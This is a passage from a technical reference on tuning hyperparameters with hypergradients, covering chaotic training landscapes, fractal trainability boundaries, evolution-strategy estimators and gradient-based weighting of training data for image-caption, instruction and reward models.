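Pearlmutter also studied Rosenbrock's function, a standard test problem with two weights and a curved valley whose walls get steeper towards the minimum. Without momentum, gradient descent can converge only if the learning rate is below about 0.002. At nearly four times that rate, it did not diverge. The weights moved along the valley until the walls became too steep, bounced back to where the valley was wider, and started again. He argues that valleys like this are common in neural networks.

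Maclaurin and colleagues warned about high learning rates in 2015, and illustrated the problem by plotting the final loss of a network with two hidden layers, trained for 50 steps, against the learning rate. Starting from low rates let them approach the best value from the side where the curve is smooth.

### Why longer runs are harder to tune

A small effect on each step can decide where a long run ends up. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) with the loss $w^2(w-3)(w-4)$, which has one minimum at $w = 0$ and a better one near $w = 3.6$. They started the weight at $w = -1.2$ and varied the momentum. With low momentum, the weight stopped at the first minimum. With more, it reached the second, and with even more, it swung between the two before settling.

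The final loss was a smooth function of the momentum after a few training steps, but after many steps it had near-vertical jumps where the run switched from one minimum to the other. Once a run has settled, its hypergradient is close to zero, even if slightly more momentum would have taken it to the better minimum. Near a jump, the hypergradient is very large but applies only over a tiny range of momentum values.

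They also trained a small neural network for 40 steps with Adam at 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, a range of 1 per cent, keeping all randomness fixed. The runs were similar at first but ended with very different weights. These rates are over 100 times Adam's usual 0.001, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training is this sensitive.

In 2021, Metz and colleagues examined a learned optimiser that trained small MNIST classifiers. The outer objective changed smoothly with the optimiser's parameters when unrolls were short, but became very rough in some places when they were longer. The variance of the hypergradient grew modestly with unroll length at some parameter values and exponentially at others. The researchers chose this example from ten candidates because it showed the instability clearly, and the objective was flat and well behaved in many random directions.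 But they also noted that optimisation tends to move towards the unstable regions.

Averaging the loss over small random changes to the optimiser's parameters produced a smooth curve. Averaging the hypergradients should give the slope of that curve, but it can take far too many samples. The error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of samples, so if the noise is 10,000 times larger than the slope, it takes 100 million samples just to reduce the noise to the size of the slope. Evolution strategies, which compare losses without backpropagation, can avoid this problem.

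### The fractal boundary

The landscape is probably roughest at the boundary between settings where training succeeds and settings where it diverges. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped this boundary for a network with 16 inputs and one hidden layer of 16 units. In the basic experiment, each point on the map was a full training run, usually of 500 steps, with its own pair of learning rates for the two layers. Every run used the same starting weights and data.

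He then zoomed in on the boundary about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time and producing images of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels. New detail kept appearing over more than ten orders of magnitude, until the limits of 64-bit arithmetic became visible. He found the same pattern in all six versions of the experiment, including one without nonlinear units, one with a single training example and one with random batches.

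A smooth curve has a fractal dimension of 1, and a curve so intricate that it fills the plane has a dimension of 2. Sohl-Dickstein's boundaries had dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98, according to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which reports similar boundaries for transformers, the architecture behind language models. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produced fractal boundaries just by adding a cosine ripple to simple losses. The fractal boundaries appeared once the ripple was strong enough to make the loss non-convex.

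These experiments concern only the boundary, and even that is smooth in places, such as where the first layer's learning rate is close to zero and training reduces to linear regression. The landscape can also be smooth well inside the region where training succeeds. But the best hyperparameters are often close to the edge of instability, as Sohl-Dickstein notes, so successful tuning moves towards the boundary.

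### Measuring metasmoothness

Engstrom and colleagues ran into these problems with their exact method, REPLAY. For standard training procedures, its hypergradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful for tuning. They therefore changed the training procedure so that the trained model changes more smoothly as its hyperparameters vary. To compare procedures, they defined a measure called metasmoothness.

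It comes from a standard idea in optimisation. A function $F$ is $\beta$-smooth if moving a distance $r$ changes its gradient by at most $\beta r$. A gradient step of size $1/\beta$ is then sure to lower the function, by at least $\|\nabla F\|^2 / (2\beta)$. Checking this condition everywhere is impossible for a training run, so they check it along one direction $v$, using three equally spaced points:

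$$S = \left| \frac{F(z + 2hv) - 2F(z + hv) + F(z)}{h^2} \right|.$$

This is the change in slope from the first interval to the second, divided by the distance $h$. Despite the name, a large value means the function is rough. The calculation does not use a hypergradient, so errors in the differentiation code cannot affect it.

The value of $S$ depends on the outer objective and is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore also defined an empirical version that looks at the trained weights instead:

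1. Choose a random direction $v$ and a small distance $h$.
2. Train three times with the same random seed, using the hyperparameters $z$, $z + hv$ and $z + 2hv$. Call the trained weights $w^{(0)}$, $w^{(1)}$ and $w^{(2)}$.
3. For each weight, check whether it moved in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third. Score 1 if it did and −1 if it reversed.
4. Average the scores, weighting each one by $d_i = |w_i^{(2)} - w_i^{(0)}|$, the total distance that weight moved.

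As a formula, this is

$$\hat{S} = \sum_i \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j} \, \text{sign}\big(w_i^{(1)} - w_i^{(0)}\big) \, \text{sign}\big(w_i^{(2)} - w_i^{(1)}\big).$$

Here a high score means smooth. Suppose a model has three weights. The first moves by 0.3 and then 0.2, the second by 0.3 and then −0.1, and the third by −0.1 and then −0.2. The net distances are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The second is subtracted because that weight reversed direction, so the score is $0.5 - 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6$. If all the weights keep moving in the same direction, the score is 1. If the three trained models are unrelated, it is 0 on average.

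A weight that moves by 0.4 and then back by 0.4 has a net change of zero, so it doesn't count towards the measure. The measure also describes only one direction from one starting point. Theoretical work can assume smoothness instead of measuring it, as *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) does by bounding the second derivatives of its outer objective.

### Making training smoother

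Engstrom and colleagues tested variations of a training procedure for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The hyperparameters were changes to the pixels of 1,000 training images, about three million numbers in all. The variations were:

| Design choice | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Width of the network, relative to the standard | 1, 1.5, 2 |
| Batch size | 250, 500, 1,000 |
| Position of batch normalisation | Before or after the activation function |
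| Factor applied to the network's final outputs | 0.125, 0.5, 1 |

Standard training procedures were not metasmooth. Putting batch normalisation before the activation function and scaling down the network's final outputs were both crucial for metasmoothness. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network using their average and spread over a batch, and the activation function is the nonlinear operation in each layer. Wider networks were also smoother, and batch size affected smoothness too.

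Making training smoother sacrificed little accuracy. Most variations reached roughly 90 to 92 per cent on the test set, and smoothness had no clear relationship with accuracy. The most accurate procedures were not always smooth, but the smoothest were nearly as accurate as the best. In a separate experiment, a standard procedure reached 92.8 per cent and a smoothed one 92.0 per cent.

To test whether the measure predicts useful hypergradients, the researchers used REPLAY to raise the validation loss by changing the training images. They raised it more for procedures with higher metasmoothness, and describe the measure as a strong predictor of success. They show this in a plot without giving a correlation, and only for one small network and one task. This test is still more relevant than checking that the landscape looks smooth, because it measures what the outer steps achieve.

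Adam needs a further change because the slope of its square root is infinite at zero, the same problem described earlier for stacked optimisers. The small constant that Adam usually adds after taking the root does not fix this, so Engstrom and colleagues add another constant, $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}$, under the root. If the running average is $10^{-12}$, the slope of the root is 500,000, but adding $10^{-7}$ reduces it to about 1,600. The constant has to be tuned for each task. Engstrom and colleagues used $10^{-7}$ for fine-tuning a language model and $10^{-17}$ for training an image-and-caption model. For the language model, a much larger constant made training less smooth, as did a much higher or lower peak learning rate.

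### Finding a learning-rate schedule

Engstrom and colleagues also used a smoothed procedure to tune a learning-rate schedule for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The hyperparameters were the learning rates at evenly spaced points in the run, with straight lines between them. Tuning started from a constant rate that was far from ideal. Each outer step moved every point up or down by the same amount, using only the sign of its hypergradient:

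$$z \leftarrow z - \eta \, \text{sign}(\nabla F(z)).$$

After 50 outer steps, the schedule performed about as well as the best one from a grid search. The grid contained "one-cycle" schedules, in which the learning rate rises to a peak and then falls. It varied the peak, its timing, and the starting and final rates. The paper's text says that the grid had over 1,000 combinations, and the listed values give 1,188, but a table caption says 528.

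Both methods used 9,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for tuning. The final comparison used the other 1,000 and averaged over five new random seeds. At an accuracy of around 94 per cent, a test on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points, so the experiment could not have detected a small difference between the schedules.

If each hypergradient takes as much compute as about six training runs, a plausible figure for REPLAY, 50 outer steps take as much as 300 runs, or about a quarter of the grid search. But the grid search can train all its models at the same time, while each outer step has to wait for the previous one. On the other hand, the grid covered only peak rates from 7 to 12, and someone had to know already that this range was good. The researchers advise against using hypergradients for a problem like this, with few hyperparameters that others have already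 tuned thoroughly. The experiment is valuable because it shows that exact hypergradients can tune a schedule through a whole training run, which implicit differentiation cannot do.

### What clipping can repair

Clipping shortens any gradient that is longer than a chosen limit. It works when the gradient's direction is right and only its size is wrong. In the example with a learning rate of 2.1, clipping the hypergradient to a length of 1 and taking an outer step of size 0.2 lowers the rate to 1.9, where training converges. Using only the hypergradient's signs, as in the schedule search, has a similar effect.

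Clipping can't correct a gradient whose direction is random, so in the chaotic example it would only make the random steps smaller. Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018), in *PIPPS*, found this randomness when they differentiated through long simulations to train controllers for physical systems. Even millions of simulated trajectories would not have averaged out the noise, whereas estimators that did not rely on backpropagation alone needed only a few hundred. In 2021, Metz and colleagues tried a range of clipping limits and learning rates on their simulated robot, and none worked.

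Clipping can also reverse the sign of the average hypergradient. Suppose nine random seeds give a hypergradient of −1 and a tenth gives 20. The average is 1.1. If the program clips each value to at most 5 before averaging, the average becomes −0.4. This may be an improvement if the 20 is an accident, but the clipped average no longer estimates the same slope.

Clipping the finished hypergradient does not help if the numbers have already overflowed. Clipping during the backward pass keeps the values finite but reduces the contribution of early training steps relative to later ones. Lee and colleagues' longest language-model run failed even with clipping during the backward pass.

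### A checklist

The following checks take a few extra training runs, which is usually little compared with a full tuning run.

1. Start with low learning rates, well inside the region where training is stable. Use the three-run procedure to compare a few versions of the training setup, and choose one that is both smooth and accurate.

2. Compare the hypergradient with finite differences. Choose a random direction $v$ of length 1 and train twice with the same seed, at $z + hv$ and $z - hv$. The quantity $(F(z+hv) - F(z-hv))/2h$ should be close to $\nabla F(z) \cdot v$. For the two-step example at the start of this reference, $h = 0.01$ gives −1.4582, and the exact value is −1.458. A very small $h$, preferably with 64-bit arithmetic, tests whether the code is correct. An $h$ as large as the planned outer step tests whether the hypergradient is useful. In chaotic training, the first test can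 succeed while the second fails.

3. Repeat the calculation with several seeds and measure the cosine of the angle between the hypergradients. For 800 hyperparameters, unrelated directions typically have a cosine within about 0.035 of zero. If the cosines are no larger than that, the hypergradient mostly reflects the seed.

4. Vary the unroll length and plot the size of the hypergradient on a logarithmic scale. A steadily rising straight line means exponential growth. Shortening the unroll can help, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) differentiates through segments of training instead of whole runs. But the sign also needs checking. When Metz and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate on MNIST in 2018, very short unrolls lowered it from a nearly ideal starting value and made the outer objective worse, while long ones raised it.

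5. Record the size of the derivative at every step of the backward pass, and the size of the hypergradient at every outer step. If either starts to grow quickly, stop tuning or return to the last good hyperparameters, because the run may be approaching the edge of stability.

6. After the first few outer steps, retrain with the new hyperparameters and fresh seeds. If the held-out loss has not improved by roughly the amount that the hypergradient predicted, try a smaller outer step before spending compute on more of them.

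## Estimating the gradient by random perturbation

When training is chaotic, an exact hypergradient mostly measures tiny local fluctuations in the outer objective. Evolution strategies instead estimate the overall slope by changing the hyperparameters at random and comparing the resulting losses. They don't use backpropagation, so their memory use does not grow with the length of training. They also work for objectives without a useful derivative, such as accuracy. Their main drawback is that the estimate gets noisier as the number of hyperparameters grows.

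### Smoothing the outer objective

Evolution strategies replace the outer objective $F(z)$ with its average over random perturbations:

$$F_\sigma(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(z + \sigma\varepsilon)\big].$$

The vector $\varepsilon$ has one entry per hyperparameter, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the perturbation. The average is smooth even where $F$ has jumps, because moving $z$ slightly only changes how likely each point is to be sampled, and those probabilities vary smoothly. Averaging also smooths out ripples much narrower than $\sigma$ but preserves broader slopes.

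To find the gradient, write the average as an integral over the sampled points $y$, where $p$ is the density of the perturbation:

$$F_\sigma(z) = \int F(y)\, p(y - z)\, dy.$$

Only $p$ depends on $z$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $p(y-z)\,(y-z)/\sigma^2$. Substituting $y = z + \sigma\varepsilon$ gives

$$\nabla F_\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[F(z+\sigma\varepsilon)\, \varepsilon\big],$$

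which contains only values of $F$. Since $-\varepsilon$ is as likely as $\varepsilon$, a program can try both and average the results:

$$\hat g = \frac{F(z+\sigma\varepsilon) - F(z-\sigma\varepsilon)}{2\sigma}\, \varepsilon.$$

Each pair takes two training runs. The subtraction removes the overall level of the loss, which would otherwise add a lot of noise.

### A rippled parabola

Metz and colleagues illustrated the advantage in 2021 with the function

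$$f(x) = 0.1 \sin(xw/\pi) + (x/10)^2 + 0.1,$$

a wide parabola with ripples that get narrower as $w$ increases. Take $w = 100$, $\sigma = 0.3$ and $x = 5$. The smoothing shrinks the ripples by a factor of about $10^{20}$, leaving the parabola's slope of 0.1. The exact derivative at this point is −1.44, which has the wrong sign.

The average of exact derivatives at randomly perturbed points also converges to 0.1, but the individual derivatives are very noisy. The table gives the standard deviation of a single sample and the number of samples needed to reduce the noise in the average to the size of the slope.

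| Estimate | Standard deviation | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative at a perturbed point | 2.25 | About 500 |
| Single perturbed value | 1.21 | About 150 |
| Pair of perturbed values | 0.18 | 4 pairs |

At nearby points, the standard deviation for a pair can reach 0.28, which still requires only eight pairs. The ripples' slope is proportional to $w$, so the derivatives get noisier as the ripples get narrower. But their height stays at 0.1, which limits how much they can affect a comparison of two values.

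With $w = 1$, the ripples are so wide that the function is already smooth, and differentiating works much better. The standard deviation is 0.003 for a derivative and 0.14 for a pair.

### The price of perturbation

Even on a perfectly straight slope, a perturbation pair is noisy, because most of a random direction has nothing to do with the gradient. If $F$ is linear with gradient $g$ and there are $m$ hyperparameters, the estimate is $(g \cdot \varepsilon)\,\varepsilon$, and its total variance is

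$$(m+1)\,\|g\|^2.$$

With 1,000 hyperparameters, it takes 1,001 pairs to reduce the noise to the length of the gradient. Changing each hyperparameter separately would take about as many runs. Tuning can make progress with fewer pairs if the outer steps are small, because the noise partly averages out over them.

Large language models seem to contradict this. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models with seven billion weights using only 30 perturbations per update. By the paper's formula for a linear objective, such an update moves the weights about 15,000 times further at right angles to the gradient than along it. For much of training, all 30 perturbed models did worse than the unperturbed one, yet the updates kept improving it. The perturbations all have nearly the same length, so curvature worsens the perturbed models by roughly the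 same amount, and comparing them still shows which directions are better.

Sideways movement does harm only if the objective curves in those directions. These experiments tuned the weights of pre-trained models, so they don't show that 30 perturbations would be enough for thousands of hyperparameters with a jagged outer objective.

The noise scale $\sigma$ also needs tuning. If it is too small, smoothing does not remove the ripples. In the example, reducing $\sigma$ from 0.3 to 0.01 changes the smoothed slope at $x = 5$ from 0.1 to −1.36. Dailey and colleagues found that smaller perturbations more often produced a model better than the current one, but that training made less progress overall.

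If $\sigma$ is too large, the smoothed objective can have a different minimum from the original. Suppose the outer objective is $\alpha - \log\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The best rate is 1, and on a logarithmic scale the loss rises faster above it than below. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to $\log\alpha$ moves the optimum to 0.96, and a standard deviation of 1 moves it to 0.61. Minimising the smoothed objective selects hyperparameters that still work after a random change. This may be useful near the edge of instability, but it is not the original goal.

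The same $\sigma$ also has a larger effect in higher dimensions, because a perturbation of $m$ hyperparameters has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{m}$. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the length is about 0.1 for 100 hyperparameters and 10 for a million. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of objectives, the estimate approaches the ordinary gradient if $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{m}$ as $m$ grows.

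### Updating before the run ends

Each pair needs two complete training runs before the first outer step, which is slow when a run has thousands of steps. Truncated evolution strategies compare losses after only $K$ steps, update the hyperparameters, and continue from there. But both perturbed copies start each unroll from the same unperturbed state, so the comparison leaves out the hyperparameters' effect on that state. This causes the short-horizon bias described earlier.

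Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, removed the bias by letting every copy keep its own state. Persistent evolution strategies, or PES, work as follows:

1. Start several pairs of copies of inner training, each with a running total $\xi = 0$.
2. For each pair, draw a new perturbation $\varepsilon$ and add it to $\xi$.
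3. Train one copy for $K$ steps with $z + \sigma\varepsilon$ and the other with $z - \sigma\varepsilon$, continuing from their own states.
4. Multiply the difference between their losses by $\xi/2\sigma$, average over the pairs, and take an outer step.
5. Repeat from step 2 until inner training ends, then reset the states and totals.

For unroll $t$, the estimate from one pair is

$$\hat g_t = \frac{1}{2\sigma} \Big( \sum_{j=1}^{t} \varepsilon_j \Big) \Big[ L_t(z + \sigma\varepsilon_1, \dots, z + \sigma\varepsilon_t) - L_t(z - \sigma\varepsilon_1, \dots, z - \sigma\varepsilon_t) \Big],$$

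where $L_t$ is the loss in that unroll, written as a function of the hyperparameters used in every unroll so far. The sum appears because the method treats the hyperparameters in each unroll as separate variables. Multiplying the loss difference by $\varepsilon_j/2\sigma$ estimates the effect of the hyperparameters used in unroll $j$, and adding these effects gives the full derivative.

In the two-step example at the start of this reference, each step contributed −0.729 to the hypergradient of the final loss. With one-step unrolls and a small $\sigma$, truncated evolution strategies estimate only the second step's contribution. Estimates from persistent evolution strategies (PES) average −1.458, the correct total.

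Adding the estimates over a run gives the gradient of the summed losses. To tune for the final loss instead, a program can score each unroll by the change in loss since the previous unroll, because these changes add up to the final loss.

PES estimates are unbiased only for the smoothed objective, and only if the hyperparameters stay fixed during the run. In practice they change after every unroll, while the copies' states still reflect the old values. Small outer steps limit the resulting error. Memory can also be a problem, because every copy needs its own weights and optimiser state. For the 100-million-weight model discussed earlier, 1,000 copies would take 1.2 terabytes, although different machines can hold different copies.

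Vicol and colleagues compared the methods on the MNIST learning-rate schedule that Wu and colleagues had used to demonstrate short-horizon bias. Inner training lasted 5,000 steps, with unrolls of 10 or 100 steps. Truncated evolution strategies settled on poor schedules, while PES reached the right region. PES also worked when the objective was validation accuracy. In another test, they used PES to tune 29 hyperparameters of a small image classifier, including the number of units in each layer. It reached a lower loss than random search and used less compute.

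### Keeping the same perturbation

PES become noisy when a run has many unrolls, because each one adds a new random perturbation. ES-Single, introduced by Vicol, Kolter and Swersky (2023), in *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single*, draws one perturbation per pair at the start of inner training and keeps it until the end. Each copy still has its own state, and the outer steps still happen after every unroll, but there is no running total:

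$$\hat g_t = \frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma} \Big[ L_t(z + \sigma\varepsilon, \dots, z + \sigma\varepsilon) - L_t(z - \sigma\varepsilon, \dots, z - \sigma\varepsilon) \Big].$$

(One of the paper's formulas omits the 2 in the denominator, which would double the estimate.) With fixed hyperparameters, the sum of these estimates over a run exactly equals the estimate from ordinary evolution strategies on the full run. The variance therefore doesn't depend on the number of unrolls.

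The difference is largest when early and late effects oppose each other. Suppose that raising a hyperparameter by one unit in the first unroll raises the final loss by 3, and raising it by one unit in the second lowers the loss by 2. Both methods give 1 on average. But PES estimates the two effects separately, so its variance is 27, compared with 2 for ES-Single. If the two effects are equal, the variances are the same.

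Li, Harrison and colleagues (2023) independently developed the same method in *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies*. They considered every possible interval for drawing new perturbations and proved that, assuming loss differences are linear in the perturbations, never drawing a new one gives the lowest variance. Vicol and colleagues, however, measured slightly lower variance for PES when a run had 10 to 100 unrolls. The proof concerns an estimate from one randomly chosen unroll, whereas Vicol and colleagues added up the estimates from a whole run, where independent perturbations can partly cancel.

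The advantage was clear in most of the experiments:

| Task | Result with one perturbation per run | Result with PES |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic problem with opposite short-term and long-term effects | Worked with as few as 4 copies | Needed about 1,000 copies |
| Learning-rate schedule for MNIST | Similar result, more stable near the optimum | Sometimes drifted away from the optimum |
| Learned optimiser, 5,000 inner steps in unrolls of 10 | Much lower loss | Poor because of noise |
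| Learned optimiser, 1,000 inner steps | Reached a given loss fastest | Took 5 times as long |

The last row comes from Li and colleagues, who also found that evolution strategies on full runs took nine times as long as their method to reach the same loss, and that truncated evolution strategies never reached it within the time allowed. Despite these results, PES is still used to train learned optimisers. *Celo2* (2026) uses it, as does *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), with unrolls of 50 steps.

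### Combining both gradients

Backpropagation is less noisy where the outer objective is smooth, and perturbation is less noisy where it is jagged. In 2018, Metz and colleagues combined the two while training a learned optimiser. Both estimates target the gradient of the same smoothed objective. One averages backpropagated gradients $g_{\text{bp}}$ at perturbed parameters, and the other, $g_{\text{es}}$, compares losses. The combination weights each by the inverse of its variance, $v_{\text{bp}}$ or $v_{\text{es}}$:

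$$g = \frac{g_{\text{bp}}/v_{\text{bp}} + g_{\text{es}}/v_{\text{es}}}{1/v_{\text{bp}} + 1/v_{\text{es}}}.$$

For the rippled parabola, backpropagation gets a weight of 0.6 per cent when $w = 100$ and more than 99.9 per cent when $w = 1$. If the two estimates are uncorrelated and their variances are known, the combination is less noisy than either estimate alone.

Early in the experiment, the variance of the backpropagated gradient was about five orders of magnitude lower than that of the perturbation estimate, but later it was about 20 orders of magnitude higher. Combining the two was more stable and gave better results than using either alone. The combination doesn't remove truncation bias, so the researchers also lengthened the unrolls from 50 to 10,000 steps during training, which proved just as important. Each sample takes two forward and two backward passes through an unroll.

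Metz and colleagues combined the estimates only once per unroll, which was simple and worked well enough. Parmas and colleagues, whose work inspired this approach, combined them at every step of the backward pass. This can reduce the noise further, because backpropagation may still work well over short stretches.

The weights can be badly wrong if the variance estimates miss rare events. Suppose the loss drops from 1 to 0 within a strip so narrow that only one perturbation in 1,000 lands in it. With 20 samples, there is a 98 per cent chance that none lands there. If none does, every derivative is zero and so is their measured variance, so the backpropagation estimate gets all the weight. The perturbation estimate can still detect the drop because it compares losses on either side of the strip.

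Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, propose a test for this. If the losses vary a lot between samples, the derivatives of a smooth function must be large or vary too. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, the test requires

$$v_{\text{bp}} \ge 1.4\, \frac{\text{Var}(F)}{\sigma^2} - 2\,\|\bar g_{\text{bp}}\|^2,$$

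where $\bar g_{\text{bp}}$ is the average of the sampled derivatives and $v_{\text{bp}}$ is the variance of a single one. If the condition fails, the program uses only the perturbation estimate. In the example, if half the samples land on each side of the drop and $\sigma = 1$, the right side is 0.35 and the left side is zero, so the test detects the problem. On standard robot-control tasks, however, weighting by variance at every time step worked well without the test, so such failures may be uncommon in practice.

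### Which estimate to use

The most reliable way to choose is to compute both estimates for a few dozen perturbations at the current hyperparameters, checking for rare jumps as above, and then multiply the variance of each by its compute per sample. The method with the smaller product is the better choice. If the better method changes during tuning, the weighted combination is preferable.

A rougher rule sets the threshold using only the number of hyperparameters, $m$. Perturbation is worth considering when the variance of a backpropagated gradient is more than about $m$ times the squared length of the smoothed gradient. With ten hyperparameters and long, chaotic runs, the variance is likely to be that high. With a million weights on training examples, the noise would have to be about 1,000 times as long as the smoothed gradient, and neither method is practical at that noise level. It is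 better to make training smoother first, as Engstrom and colleagues did, and then backpropagate.

Of the two methods, only perturbation works for objectives without useful derivatives, such as accuracy. For long runs, keeping the same perturbation throughout is the best default, because it is simpler than PES and usually less noisy.

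## Using hypergradients to choose and weight training data

Hypergradients are well suited to choosing training data because each training example can have its own hyperparameter, and reverse-mode differentiation can handle millions of hyperparameters at once.

### A weight for every example

Let $\ell_i(w)$ be the loss on training example $i$, and $z_i$ the weight of that example. Gradient descent on the weighted loss takes the steps

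$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha \sum_i z_i \nabla \ell_i(w_t).$$

The direct effect of $z_i$ on a step is $-\alpha \nabla \ell_i(w_t)$, so the hypergradient is

$$\frac{dF}{dz_i} = -\alpha \sum_t a_{t+1} \cdot \nabla \ell_i(w_t).$$

Here $a_{t+1}$ is the derivative of the outer objective with respect to the model's weights after step $t$, and the sum covers the steps whose batch contains example $i$. The outer objective is usually the loss on a target set, a small collection of examples of what the model should do well. If the derivative with respect to an example's weight is negative, giving that example slightly more weight would lower the target loss.

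With only one training step, the formula compares a training example's gradient with the gradient of the target loss, and the example helps if the two point in similar directions. LESS, a filter from 2024, ranks examples by a version of this comparison. Differentiating through more steps also accounts for how later training changes an example's effect.

### Adding and removing copies

Some training programs accept only a list of examples, so the only way to give an example more weight is to repeat it. Engstrom and colleagues therefore tuned the number of copies, $c_i$, with a method they call metagradient descent. A whole number has no derivative, so they used the effect of a tiny extra weight to decide whether to add or remove a copy:

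1. Train on a dataset with $c_i$ copies of each example.
2. At one late step, add $\sum_i z_i \ell_i(w)$ to the loss, with every $z_i$ equal to zero. This leaves training unchanged but makes the result differentiable with respect to $z$.
3. Compute the hypergradient $g$ with REPLAY, their checkpointing method.
4. Pick a random fraction $p$ of the examples. Add a copy of each one whose $g_i$ is negative, and remove a copy of each one whose $g_i$ is positive.
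5. Train again on the new dataset and repeat.

As a formula, the update is

$$c \leftarrow \max\big(c - m \odot \text{sign}(g), \; 0\big),$$

where each entry of $m$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight $w$, which starts at 0. It trains for two steps with a learning rate of 0.5 on the average of $(w - y_i)^2/2$ over three examples with $y = 1$, $2$ and $-3$. The target loss is $(w-1)^2/2$, and the extra weights on the examples enter at the second step.

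| Copies of each example | Final weight | Target loss | Hypergradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5, −1, 1.5 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 1.125 | 0.008 | 0.016, 0.078, −0.234 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Updating all three counts turns the first dataset into the second. Updating all three again turns the second back into the first, because the update uses only the hypergradient's sign and so doesn't shrink as the hypergradient does. If the second update changes only the middle count, it produces the best dataset instead. Updating a random fraction of the counts makes such cycles less likely.

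Signed updates also tend to enlarge the dataset, because a count of zero can rise but not fall. Engstrom and colleagues therefore fixed the dataset's size after some outer steps. They then changed only the examples with the most positive and most negative hypergradients, which worked better than choosing examples at random.

### Results on image captions and instructions

DataComp is a competition to select training data for CLIP, the model that matches images to captions. Its small version provides 12.8 million image–caption pairs and fixes the model and the length of training. The score is an average over 38 tasks.

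| Selection method | Score |
|---|---|
| No filtering | 0.13 |
| Best method from the organisers | 0.17 |
| Previous best entry | 0.18 |
| Metagradient descent | 0.22 |

The improvement over the previous best result is large, and overtaking that result took only a few outer steps. The researchers also had only about 80 per cent of the original pool, because many of the image links had stopped working.

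However, they drew their target set from the training data of 27 of the 38 test tasks. They kept separate validation examples and did not tune on the test examples, but the selection was still fitted to those tasks. They also did not compare the method with a simpler filter fitted to the same target set. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would choose data for a model whose tasks are not known in advance.

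In a second experiment, Engstrom and colleagues selected data from a pool of 270,679 examples to teach Gemma-2B to follow instructions. The target sets had only 57 examples for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 23 for BBH, a test of reasoning.

| Training data | MMLU accuracy | BBH accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Selected by LESS | 41.8% | 35.2% |
| Selected by metagradient descent | 42.5% | 36.7% |

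The gains are small. The BBH test has 920 questions, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the improvement of 1.5 points could be due to chance. The MMLU test is about 20 times larger, but the paper does not report the variation between training runs.

Tuning also overfitted the target set, as the loss on the target examples kept falling relative to the loss on separate validation examples. This is unsurprising, since there were thousands of counts for each target example. The researchers used the validation examples to decide which outer step to keep, but they had only 228 for MMLU and 46 for BBH.

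The same gradient can be used to damage a model. Engstrom and colleagues adjusted 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images to raise the held-out loss, which cut test accuracy from 92 to 78 per cent.

### Weighting data for reward models

A reward model scores the answers of a language model, and developers use these scores to train chatbots. It learns from pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. If the preferred answer scores $r_+$ and the rejected one $r_-$, the loss is

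$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_+ - r_-)}},$$

which is 0.693 for a model that gives both answers the same score. The data are noisy, because people disagree and some votes come from bots.

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, published in October 2026, Driss, Frick and colleagues tuned a continuous weight for each pair. They split each training run into segments, usually ten, and took an outer step after each segment instead of after a full run. The program trains the model through a segment, computes the hypergradient of the target loss at the end of it, and updates the example weights. After the last segment, it resets the model but keeps the example weights. With 155,577 pairs in batches of 128, each of the ten segments lasts about 120 steps.

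Very short segments did markedly worse, and short-horizon bias is a likely cause. The researchers suggest that using such short segments may explain some earlier failures of example weighting, since many methods differentiate through only one or a few steps.

The main comparison used a model with half a billion weights. The target and test sets each had 6,796 pairs about science, mathematics and programming, while the training pairs covered all kinds of questions. TracIn, influence functions and TRAK estimate how much each training example contributes to the target loss and keep only the highest-scoring ones. All the methods used the same target set.

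| Method | Test loss, keeping 10% of the data | Test loss, keeping 90% |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 1.739 | 0.643 |
| Influence functions | 1.764 | 0.627 |
| TRAK | 1.023 | 0.619 |

Training on the whole pool with tuned weights reached 0.578, 15 per cent below training without weights. Tuned weights also beat the best selection method on three other pools, by 0.025 to 0.033. Each selection method's result comes from a single training run, but the advantage was consistent.

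The selection methods did worse than guessing when they discarded most of the data, possibly because the data they kept had different patterns from the full pool. In the tenth that TracIn kept, people had preferred the shorter answer in 81 per cent of pairs, compared with 40 per cent in the full pool. A model trained on such a selection can learn to judge answers by their length.

Anyone with a small, high-quality dataset could also train on it. One experiment tested this by adding science, mathematics and programming pairs to a general pool of 33,000. For every budget of these pairs, using 250 as the target set and training on the rest gave the best results, better than either training on all of them or reserving all of them for the target set.

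### Weights that carry over to new data

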